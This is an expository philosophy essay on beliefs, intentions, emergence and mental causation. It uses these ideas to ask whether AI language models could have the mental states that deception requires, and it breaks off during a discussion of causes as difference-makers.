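# Beliefs and Intentions in Physical Systems: Theories of Mind and the Question of AI Deception

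## What beliefs and intentions are, and why deception needs them

People explain one another's behaviour by mental states such as belief and intention, and philosophers usually define deception in terms of these two. Suppose Steffi tells Paul there is no philosophy talk on Friday. There is one, but Paul believes her and misses it. If Steffi knew about the talk and wanted Paul to stay away, she lied to him. If she had misread the calendar and thought Friday was free, she made an honest mistake. If she was half asleep and just repeating what she had told callers all the previous week, her answer was closer to a reflex, because she had no belief about this Friday and no intention regarding Paul. Steffi's words and Paul's resulting false belief are the same in all three cases, but what Steffi believed and intended is different in each.

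The honest-mistake version comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), where it serves as a problem for the dictionary. If deceiving is just causing someone to believe what is false, Steffi deceives Paul even when she is sincerely wrong, and a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. Many philosophers find that too broad. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Mislead" then remains as the wider word, for causing false beliefs with or without meaning to. (Rival definitions exist, and some philosophers do allow inadvertent deception.)

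Lying depends even more plainly on the speaker's state of mind. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional account, the prisoner lied, even though his statement was true and he deceived nobody about where the comrade was. So we can't identify lies just by checking whether statements are true.

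If a chatbot in Steffi's place tells a user something false and the user believes it, the chatbot has misled the user. It has deceived them only if it believed its statement was false and intended the user to accept it, which requires that a machine can have beliefs and intentions at all.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state of taking a stance toward a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting one as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while somebody else may doubt or fear that it does.

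Interpreting a mind or a machine requires identifying both a proposition and the attitude taken toward it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active inside an AI system would not show whether the system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition is not enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal.

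In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. The word doesn't imply doubt or deliberation. For example, people believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk. To desire something is to want it to be true.

Intention is harder to define. It is a commitment to doing something or bringing something about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in holding that even one's strongest desire is not such a commitment. A diner may want the chocolate cake more than anything else on the menu, but she does not intend to order it until she decides to. The entry describes three forms of intention: a plan for the future (she intends to order cake), the purpose behind an act (she waves with the intention of catching the waiter's eye), and intentional action (she waves intentionally). The traditional definition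 of deception uses the adverb "intentionally", and philosophers disagree about how acting intentionally relates to the state of intending.

They also disagree about whether intention is a propositional attitude. "I intend to go home" names an action, and rewording it as "I intend that I go home" changes the meaning, because the new sentence sounds like a policy of going home regularly. Some philosophers conclude that people intend actions, not propositions. Others reply that intending to go home is intending that one will get home by going home. Deception fits either view fairly easily, because Steffi's intention to fool Paul is also an intention that Paul believe there is no talk.

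The content of an attitude is what it represents as true, or what would have to be true for it to be fulfilled. When Galileo believed that the earth moves, his belief was about the earth, and its content was that the earth moves. Philosophers call this property of being about something "intentionality". The label is confusing because the property has no special connection with intending to act. Hopes, fears, beliefs and intentions all have it, so "aboutness" is a safer word.

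Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence *c* that it is open must satisfy *c* = 3(1 − *c*), so *c* = 0.75. A bet is the standard way to make this number concrete. She should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed.

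Believing something may not be the same as having a high enough credence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of a person holding one ticket in a large fair lottery. She may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still treat the matter as open, yet flatly believe that her son is at school on a credence well below that. If both attitudes are reasonable, she can believe one claim without believing another in which she has more credence, and measuring how confident a system is would not by itself show what it believes.

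### Direction of fit

Beliefs should match the world, whereas the world has to change to match desires and intentions. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys jam instead, the mistake is in his shopping, but if he buys jam and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A belief resembles the record, and a desire or an intention resembles the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts the contrast in terms of success, with beliefs being true or false and desires being satisfied or unsatisfied.

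A deceiver needs both beliefs and intentions. Steffi the liar has a belief that fits the world (there is a talk) and an intention to change part of the world, Paul's mind, by giving him a false belief.

The philosopher Michael Smith tried to use direction of fit to identify which states are beliefs by describing what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the content that *p* is false. A desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and to dispose its owner to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that this attempt fails. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry, because she takes the puddles for an illusion. So a perception dislodges a belief only if the perceiver accepts the perception as accurate,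 and accepting it as accurate is itself a belief. Smith's account would then explain belief by means of belief. The account also has trouble with desire, because a fair-weather fan's desire for her team to win disappears when the team starts losing, just as a belief is supposed to.

Direction of fit seems a good way to sort states already counted as attitudes, but it is a poor test of whether something has attitudes at all. Suppose a thermostat reads 60 degrees and is set to 70. The reading is supposed to match the room, and the heating runs until the room matches the setting, so even a thermostat has states with both directions of fit. Chalmers is willing to say that it represents a temperature and has a goal. He calls such states "generalized" propositional attitudes, a looser category he introduces partly so that researchers can study AI systems without first settling whether those systems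 have minds. He does not conclude that thermostats have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses simpler definitions, in which beliefs are representations of what things are like and desires are representations of a state to be achieved. It finds good reasons to regard many AI systems as having both. But under these definitions, a thermostat arguably has both too. Much of the dispute about machine belief is over what else to require, whether an internal representation that plays the right role or a rich enough pattern of behaviour.

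### Occurrent and dispositional states

A belief is occurrent when it is active in someone's mind, and dispositional when it is inactive but would become active if something prompted it. Harry believes plaid ties are hideous, but he rarely thinks about them. When a colleague walks in wearing one and the judgment comes to mind, his belief is occurrent. For the rest of the week, including while he is asleep, it is dispositional. Intentions divide in the same way. Someone who plans to visit her sister in June has that intention all spring, though she acts on it only when she books the train.

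An attitude can be occurrent without being conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an attitude can guide what someone does without their being aware of it, and that other people sometimes notice it first.

### What a language model is

The AI systems at the centre of the dispute are language models. This outline of how they work follows *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026). A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers update based on the surrounding tokens. These temporary numbers are called activations. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and they normally stay fixed after training. The network outputs a probability for every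 token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, the token "be" has a high probability. Software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

Training sets the weights. The network first predicts the next token across a body of text, often trillions of words long, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The resulting system continues text well but is bad at following instructions. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, to make helpful and honest answers more likely. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. To build an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model's text can then trigger actions, and the results come back to it as more text.

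Chalmers applies the distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes to a model's weights and activations. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, its weights would encode the dispositional belief, which is there even when nobody is using the model, and its activations would encode the occurrent belief when a question about France triggers it. Whether models have such beliefs is still an open question, but researchers can use this mapping to decide where to look for them.

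Some critics argue that a language model cannot believe or intend anything because it only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument fails because later training rewards things other than accurate prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system does. Natural selection favoured animals that left descendants, but nobody infers that leaving descendants is all that animals do. Showing that this argument fails does not establish that models have beliefs, which would need an argument of its own.

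The opposite mistake is to treat a model's token probabilities as its credences. A model can give the token "yes" a probability of 0.9 without having a credence of 0.9 in anything, because the probability is assigned to a piece of text, while a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that nobody has a reliable way to infer a model's credences from its token probabilities.

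### Attitudes, consciousness and moral status

People often confuse three questions about AI systems: whether a system has attitudes such as belief and intention, whether it is conscious, and whether it matters morally. As traditionally defined, deception depends directly only on attitudes. For example, a newborn baby matters morally and is presumably conscious, but it cannot deceive anyone.

Here, something matters morally if others ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. Many people assume that only conscious beings qualify. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests that an AI system it calls Antony might qualify because of its agency or desires, even if it lacked the capacity for consciousness. That would be a reason to care whether AI systems have desires. The moral question is still separate from the question about deception, because an investigator could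 establish that a system had set out to mislead its users without deciding what, if anything, people owe it.

A being is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that being. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but they describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Even if this consensus is right, it does not follow that these models have no beliefs. People seem to have attitudes that never become conscious. For example, fluent speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and if this requires knowing the rules, they are unaware of that knowledge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) adds that if aliens visited, people could plausibly learn, after enough contact, that the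 aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether their inner workings gave rise to consciousness.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likewise applies different standards of evidence to beliefs and consciousness. It argues that everyday practice gives a defeasible basis for ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand those states in metaphysically undemanding terms, but it urges greater caution about consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several other recent arguments that AI systems could have beliefs, desires or conceptual understanding without being sentient.

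Some philosophers deny that a system can have beliefs or desires without the capacity for consciousness. John Searle held that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious, which would rule out beliefs in a system that could never be conscious. According to hedonic theories of desire, wanting something involves being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system incapable of feeling could not want anything. Anyone who argues that a machine cannot deceive because it is not conscious has to defend a premise of this kind.

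## How mental properties could emerge from physical ones

A brain is made of cells, the cells are made of molecules, and no molecule believes or intends anything. Most philosophers still accept that a person's beliefs depend on physical facts, but they disagree about what kind of dependence this is. On some views, a machine organised in the right way would have beliefs. On others, whether it would have them depends on further laws of nature that nobody has discovered.

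### Supervenience

Philosophers usually express the dependence of mental properties on physical ones as supervenience. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another set, B, if no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco landscape molecule for molecule. The copy must weigh the same as the original, because a painting's weight supervenes on its molecular makeup. But only the original is by El Greco, so authorship does not supervene on molecular makeup alone and also depends on the painting's history.

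Mental properties supervene on physical ones, then, if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Much depends on the word "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix* defines a weak version that compares only things within the same possible world (a complete way things could have been):

*For any possible world w and any x and y in w, if x and y have the same B-properties, they have the same A-properties.*

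This version allows a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has a mind, since physical duplicates within that world would all be alike in lacking one. A stronger version compares things across worlds and rules out a mindless physical duplicate of a person in any of the worlds compared. Anyone using it still has to specify whether the comparison covers all logically possible worlds or only those with our laws of nature.

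Even the strong version does not explain anything. Two squares cannot differ in area without differing in side length, or in side length without differing in area. Each property supervenes on the other, so supervenience does not establish which depends on which. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes it as a pattern of covariation and reports a worry dating from the 1980s that the pattern might only be a sign of some underlying relation. Many philosophers now prefer to talk about grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case.

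Several theories of mind accept supervenience but explain it differently. Identity theorists hold that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state, as water is H₂O. Supervenience follows because any mental difference would then be a physical difference. Non-reductive physicalists deny that a belief is any one kind of physical state, usually because creatures with different physical makeups could share it, but they think the physical facts about each creature are enough for it to have beliefs. Property dualists hold that physical things have mental properties in addition to their physical ones, and that laws of nature connect the two kinds of property.

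Emergentists try to show that mental properties can depend on physical ones and still be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* places them between extreme dualists, who reject the dependence, and reductionists, who reject the autonomy. A strong emergentist is close to a property dualist, and usually adds that the new properties appear only in certain complex wholes and have effects of their own. A weak emergentist can be a physicalist. Physicalists, whether reductionists or weak emergentists, deny that an exact physical duplicate of Steffi, living in an exact physical duplicate of our world, could lack a mental life. Property dualists and strong emergentists think the duplicate could lack one if the laws of nature had been different.

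### The British emergentists

Emergentists usually trace their tradition to "Of the Composition of Causes", a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843). Mill observed that mechanical causes add up. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Chemical causes do not add up like this. Water has none of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and nobody who knew all about the gelatine and fibrin in a tongue could have predicted that it would taste things. Mill called the new laws that take over in such cases "heteropathic". He still thought science could explain life, because he expected that a few simple laws of life, once discovered, would combine to explain the complicated facts.

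According to Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, George Henry Lewes coined the word "emergent" later, in 1875, and it became popular only in the 1920s. Samuel Alexander began *The Clue to Quality*, a chapter of his 1920 book *Space, Time, and Deity*, with the relation between mind and brain, then asked how the levels of nature are related in general. He thought investigators had to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", since their existence "admits no explanation". Conwy Lloyd Morgan similarly advised in 1923 that we "consider and bow the head".

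C. D. Broad (1925) gave a more precise definition in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. He imagined a whole made up of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R, and called a property of the whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation and in other arrangements. A clock's behaviour is not emergent, because someone who had never seen a clock could predict it from a description of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. The properties of silver chloride seemed emergent to Broad. Silver and chlorine do determine them, since anything with the same composition has the same properties. But as far as anyone then knew, chemists could discover those properties only by examining silver chloride itself, not by studying other compounds of silver and of chlorine.

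Broad accepted what philosophers now call supervenience, but denied that the higher properties could be deduced from the lower ones. He proposed instead that trans-ordinal laws link one level (or "order") of nature to the next. These are basic laws stating that wholes of a certain makeup have a certain further property. Broad saw nothing unscientific in them, since once discovered they support predictions and suggest experiments like any other law. Their one peculiarity is that nobody can discover them before encountering an example of the higher level.

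Broad allowed that chemistry might turn out to be mechanistic, but he thought that the laws connecting matter with smells and colours had to be emergent either way. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry were mechanistic, the archangel could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, and that ammonia dissolves in water, but not what ammonia smells like. He could predict the changes in the lining of a person's nose and in the olfactory nerves, but he would have to smell the gas himself, or hear about it from someone who had, to know that a smell came with them.

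### Did quantum mechanics refute them?

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that advances in physics soon undermined the emergentists' best examples. In 1927, two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate the bond in a hydrogen molecule. Physicists could now begin to explain chemical bonding by the behaviour of electrons and nuclei, without basic laws special to chemistry. If that approach works in general, the archangel could predict the properties of silver chloride. McLaughlin understood emergentism as the view that complex arrangements of matter produce new forces in addition to the fundamental ones. He found no philosophical mistake in this view, but concluded that it was false of chemistry and, on the evidence, of life too.

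Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute the history. They found no sign that anyone at the time thought quantum mechanics had refuted emergentism, and they point out that the physicist Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact. They attribute the movement's decline to philosophical criticism, including the complaint that emergentists asked people to accept emergence without giving any reason to believe in it. They may well be right about the decline, but Broad's chemical examples still fail, and Hilbert and Sartenaer do not contest McLaughlin's conclusion that emergentism is false.

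Strong emergence still has defenders in chemistry, particularly for molecular structure, as Seifert (2022) notes in *Open questions on emergence in chemistry*. Acetone and propionaldehyde, for example, contain the same atoms arranged differently. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, explains that compounds like these have identical Hamiltonians (the expression for a system's energy from which quantum mechanics calculates its behaviour), so nobody can strictly derive their different structures from it. The philosopher Robin Hendry goes further and thinks that molecules act on their parts. On his criterion, which *The strong emergence of molecular structure* discusses, a whole acts on its parts if it behaves differently from how the more basic laws alone would make it behave.

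Chemists may have failed to derive molecular structure simply because, in practice, they never solve the full equation for a molecule. But if Hendry is right, strong emergence is everywhere, including in the materials of a computer, so it would not distinguish minds from other physical systems.

### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Scientists who call something emergent usually mean the weak kind. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997), the paper that made "weak emergence" a standard term, defines it without reference to anyone's expectations. Under its definition, a property of a whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from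 the rules governing the parts, together with outside conditions such as the starting state, but only by simulation, which means working through what the parts do step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It has a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. Those are all the rules. The pattern below is a glider (# marks a living cell):

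```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell dies because it has only one living neighbour. The dead cell under the middle of the row of three comes alive because it has exactly three living neighbours. At step 4, the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. No cell has moved, and the rules include nothing about gliders or motion, but the glider's path follows entirely from the rules and the starting pattern.

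Chalmers treats gliders as a clear case of weak emergence, since someone who knew only the rules would probably not expect them. Bedau's stricter definition covers only behavior that can't be predicted without running the system. Someone who has seen a lone glider repeat itself after four steps can work out, without running the game further, that it will move 1,000 cells along the diagonal in 4,000 steps. But in general, the only way to find out whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider is to run the game. The R pentomino, a pattern of just five cells, keeps changing and producing gliders for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and as far as anyone knows, this could only have been discovered by running it.

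Gliders can carry signals, and larger patterns can act as logic gates, so the Game of Life can run any computer program. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down.

Bedau points out in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that even a calculator far faster than any human would have to go through every step of the simulation. If the simulation is finite, the calculator will eventually reach the answer, whereas Broad's archangel could not work out what ammonia smells like by any amount of calculation.

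Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's definition is too broad. She adds the condition that the state of the whole must be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a complete list of the parts. "A glider heading down and to the right" is such a description, but patternless noise has none, even if only simulation could have predicted it. Beliefs seem to meet this condition, since "She believes there is no talk on Friday" is a very short description of something that involves a huge number of neurons.

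### Consciousness and belief

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and he gives two arguments. First, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. Second, it seems coherent to suppose that a world could be physically identical to ours but without consciousness. If he is right, facts about consciousness do not follow from physical facts alone. He still expects that duplicating a person's brain state in our world would duplicate their experience, because basic laws connect the two. He compares these laws to Broad's trans-ordinal laws. Many physicalists, who hold that the physical facts settle all the others, reply that the arguments show only a limit on what people can deduce or imagine.

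Belief looks easier to deduce. Suppose a caretaker smells ammonia and believes that a bottle is leaking. The archangel could predict that she will open a window, search the cupboard, warn her colleagues, and stop worrying if she finds every bottle sealed. If believing that a bottle is leaking is just being in a state with causes and effects like these, he could deduce that she believes it, even though he could not deduce what the smell is like for her. Hilbert and Sartenaer report that McLaughlin drew this conclusion about every mental property that has a functional analysis (an account in terms of what it does). Chalmers similarly claims that an unlimited intelligence that knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce all other high-level facts.

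Not everyone separates belief from consciousness in this way. Broad counted mentality in general as emergent. Chalmers, in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, reports that Broad listed seventeen possible views of mind and matter and was left with three, all of which make mentality emergent. Searle held that mental states must be at least potentially conscious. If the physical facts do not determine whether a system could be conscious, they cannot determine whether it has beliefs in Searle's sense. Belief would then be strongly emergent too, but only because it depends on consciousness. It is less clear whether Searle himself was a strong emergentist about aboutness, and O'Connor and Wong (2015), who cite him on the subject in *Notes to Emergent Properties*, find his exact view hard to determine.

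Other philosophers doubt that even consciousness is strongly emergent. Daniel Dennett argued that people have illusory beliefs about their own experience. If so, there may be less to explain than Chalmers supposes. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no sign that any active science uses it. In his later paper, though, he allows that consciousness might be strongly emergent.

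Another objection is that if an emergent property moved particles in ways the fundamental laws do not predict, those laws would be wrong about what happens inside brains, and no experiment has shown that they are. Chalmers can avoid this objection by treating consciousness as a new quality that does not affect particles. But then it is hard to see how consciousness could influence what anyone does, which is close to the dilemma Jaegwon Kim posed for emergentists.

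### What each view implies for machines

Suppose some mental property, M, is strongly emergent. A basic law then connects M to physical systems, and people know of M only from humans and perhaps other animals. Two possible laws are:

- Anything with organisation F has M.
- Anything with organisation F that consists of living neurons has M.

Human brains fit both laws equally well, so studying them cannot show which is true. The laws make different predictions about a silicon system with organisation F. A complete physical description of that system would not show whether it has M, because on this view M does not follow from physical facts. Broad advised finding an example of the higher level and examining it. That works for silver chloride, but it is little use for consciousness, because nobody can observe consciousness directly in anyone else.

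If M is weakly emergent, it needs no further law, and whether a silicon system has M follows from how its parts are arranged and what they do. (If M is like the authorship of a painting, it also depends on the system's history and surroundings.) Current computers might still lack part of the organisation that belief requires. The claim that belief is weakly emergent does not specify that organisation, so a theory of belief has to. But investigators could in principle find out whether a machine has beliefs by studying it.

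The Game of Life can run any program, so a big enough grid could run a language model. If belief depended only on organisation, the pattern of cells would believe whatever the model believed. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to think that belief requires something more, such as a body or the right history.

Weak emergence also undermines a common argument against machine belief. Developers can read every weight in their models, just as anyone can read the rules of Life, but they learn most of what a model does by running it. Seeing only arithmetic in the weights does not show that a model has no beliefs, since a list of living cells can also describe a glider without naming it.

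### "Emergent abilities" in language models

AI researchers use "emergent" in a different sense. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, and so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply.

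In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model has the same independent probability *p* of getting each token right. The probability that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so smooth improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in the score.

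The choice of metric may not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks performance began to improve only past a certain point in training, even when they used smoother measures. In 2025 David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued that a jump in scores is not enough to show emergence as complexity scientists understand it. In their view, researchers would also have to show that the model's internal organisation had changed in a way that allowed a simpler description of how it works.

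The original dispute is about whether anyone could have predicted the abilities of larger models from those of smaller ones. The question about minds is how a single system's beliefs, if it has any, are related to its parts. An ability could improve smoothly with size and still be weakly emergent in every model that has it, and a sudden jump in arithmetic scores would not show that a model believed its answers.

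## Whether emergent mental states can cause behaviour

Suppose Steffi plans to tell Paul there is no talk on Friday so that he will stay away. When he calls, she is half asleep and just repeats what she told callers all last week. Paul ends up with the false belief she intended him to have, but she hasn't deceived him intentionally, because her intention did not influence what she said. If intentions never influenced what people say, nobody would ever deceive anyone on the traditional definition.

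The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) makes the point about action in general. If minds did not influence behaviour, sounds would come out of people's mouths, but nobody would mean anything by them. (A minority of philosophers, the noncausalists, think that reasons explain actions without causing them.)

Events in Steffi's brain clearly move her lips, but philosophers dispute whether they do so because they amount to an intention. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) borrows an example from Fred Dretske in which a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, and the meaning of the words is irrelevant. Perhaps a brain event's mental properties are just as irrelevant to what the event causes.

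### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument for this conclusion. It has four premises:

- Distinctness: mental properties are not identical to physical properties.
- Supervenience: whatever has a mental property also has a physical property that guarantees it.
- Completeness: every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- No overdetermination: physical effects do not systematically have two separate sufficient causes.

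Consider again the caretaker who smells ammonia, believes that a bottle is leaking and opens a window.

```
belief that a bottle is leaking
        ^                  \
        |                   \
    guarantees               causes?
        |                      \
        |                       v
state of her neurons --causes--> her hand opens the window
```

The movement of her hand is a physical effect, so Completeness implies that some physical state was enough to cause it. We can suppose that this was the neural state that guarantees her belief. Distinctness implies that the belief is not that neural state. If the belief also caused the movement, the movement would have two sufficient causes, and so would every other human action. Two bullets from a firing squad may each be enough to kill the victim, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every human action were like that.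 The belief therefore does not cause the movement.

Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, argues that a neural state guarantees a belief at the same moment, rather than producing it later as a spark produces a fire. Kim therefore rejects the view that the neurons cause the belief and the belief then causes the hand to move.

The argument also applies to reasoning, in which one mental state leads to another. Suppose the caretaker's belief leads her to form an intention to search the cupboard. That intention has its own neural base, which guarantees it no matter what happened earlier. According to Kim, the belief can cause the intention only by causing this neural base, just as ibuprofen relieves pain by changing the neural state behind it. So if beliefs cannot have physical effects, they cannot cause intentions either.

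*Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* describes the exclusion problem as a set of principles that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together. The usual argument for Distinctness is that creatures as different as humans and octopuses could share a mental state. The main support for Completeness is that physicists have explained a great many physical events without needing a separate mental cause. Some also appeal to the conservation of energy, but that argument is weaker because, as Broad noted, a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without adding any.

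Strong emergentists can reject Completeness, though no experiment supports them. Few philosophers want to give up Supervenience, which even the British emergentists accepted. Most of the debate is therefore about the other two premises, or about whether to accept the conclusion.

### Epiphenomenalism

Anyone who accepts this conclusion is an epiphenomenalist, someone who thinks that physical events cause mental states but mental states cause nothing. Samuel Alexander objected that something with no effects "might as well, and undoubtedly would in time be abolished". Epiphenomenalists must also either deny that anyone has ever lied in order to mislead or explain what "in order to" means without appealing to causation.

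The psychologist Daniel Wegner defended a narrower version on experimental grounds. Drawing on work by Benjamin Libet, he argued that nonconscious processes produce conscious willing and are the real causes of action. Even if he is right, some of those processes might be beliefs and intentions. Kim's argument would also threaten their causal role, because it applies to any mental property distinct from its physical base.

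### Reduction

Kim's own solution was to deny Distinctness wherever possible. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim, 1999) takes the reduction of the gene to DNA as its model. That reduction has three steps: defining a gene by its causal role, as whatever transmits characteristics from parents to offspring; finding that DNA fills that role; and explaining how DNA does so. A belief could be reduced in the same way if philosophers could define it by its causes and effects and scientists could find the neural state that has them. Each instance of the belief would then have exactly the causal powers of that neural state, and Kim sees no good reason to count them as two things. On this view, the caretaker's belief causes the window to open because it is the same thing as the neural state that does so.

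In his later work Kim accepted this solution for beliefs and desires, but not for the felt quality of experience, which he thought could not be defined by its causes and effects. So he took the exclusion argument to show that what a pain feels like has no effects, though he held that beliefs do.

A drawback of this solution is that a psychological law that holds for humans may give little reason to expect the same of Martians. If different physical states fill the role of a belief in the two species, Kim would say that the word "belief" groups together different properties, much as "jade" covers two different minerals. Block replies that a property can sometimes figure in a single law even when its physical basis varies. Rigid bodies made of diamond and glass obey the same law of conservation of angular momentum, although only diamond is crystalline. Rigidity seems to be one causally effective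 property with several physical bases, and belief might be another.

### Letting both causes stand

Other philosophers keep Distinctness but deny that a mental property and its physical base compete. In 1992 Stephen Yablo compared them to a determinable (a general property, such as red) and one of its determinates (a more specific way of having that property, such as scarlet). The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains his best-known example, a pigeon called Sophie who has been trained to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, its being scarlet is enough to make her peck, but it would be strange to conclude that its being red is irrelevant. Yablo thinks its being red is the better candidate for the cause, because scarlet is too specific, given that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. If having certain neurons firing is a way of believing that a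 bottle is leaking, as being scarlet is a way of being red, then the belief and the neural state don't compete either.

The comparison may not hold. Determinates of the same determinable exclude each other, so a surface cannot be scarlet and crimson all over at once. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the relation between mental and physical properties does not meet this condition or two others, and that loosening Yablo's account to allow for this would leave it with nothing distinctive. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that the comparison also fails on two common accounts of the mental, token identity and dispositional theories. Even if both objections are right, the pigeon example still shows that a sufficient condition can be too specific to be the best answer to a question about causes.

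Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson instead hold that a mental property's causal powers are a subset of those of its physical base. The caretaker's neural state can make her open the window, and it can also produce a particular trace on a brain scanner. Her belief has only the first of these powers. Kim's reduction gives an instance of a belief all the powers of its base, whereas this view gives it only some, so the belief and its base remain distinct. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, but nobody counts that as a coincidence, because the foot is part of Gus. Likewise, what the belief does is part of what the neural state does.

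Philosophers disagree about whether the subset view avoids overdetermination or just makes it harmless. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* argues that the answer depends on what causation is, which the subset view alone does not settle. The view also does not help strong emergentists, who hold that mental properties have powers their physical bases lack.

### Causes as difference-makers

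James Woodward, Christian List and Peter Menzies all address that underlying question by understanding causes as things that make a difference. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give two conditions for F to make a difference to G:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

They borrow a case from Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firings can produce the same overall rate, so many exact neural patterns could underlie a monkey's intention to reach for a certain piece of fruit.

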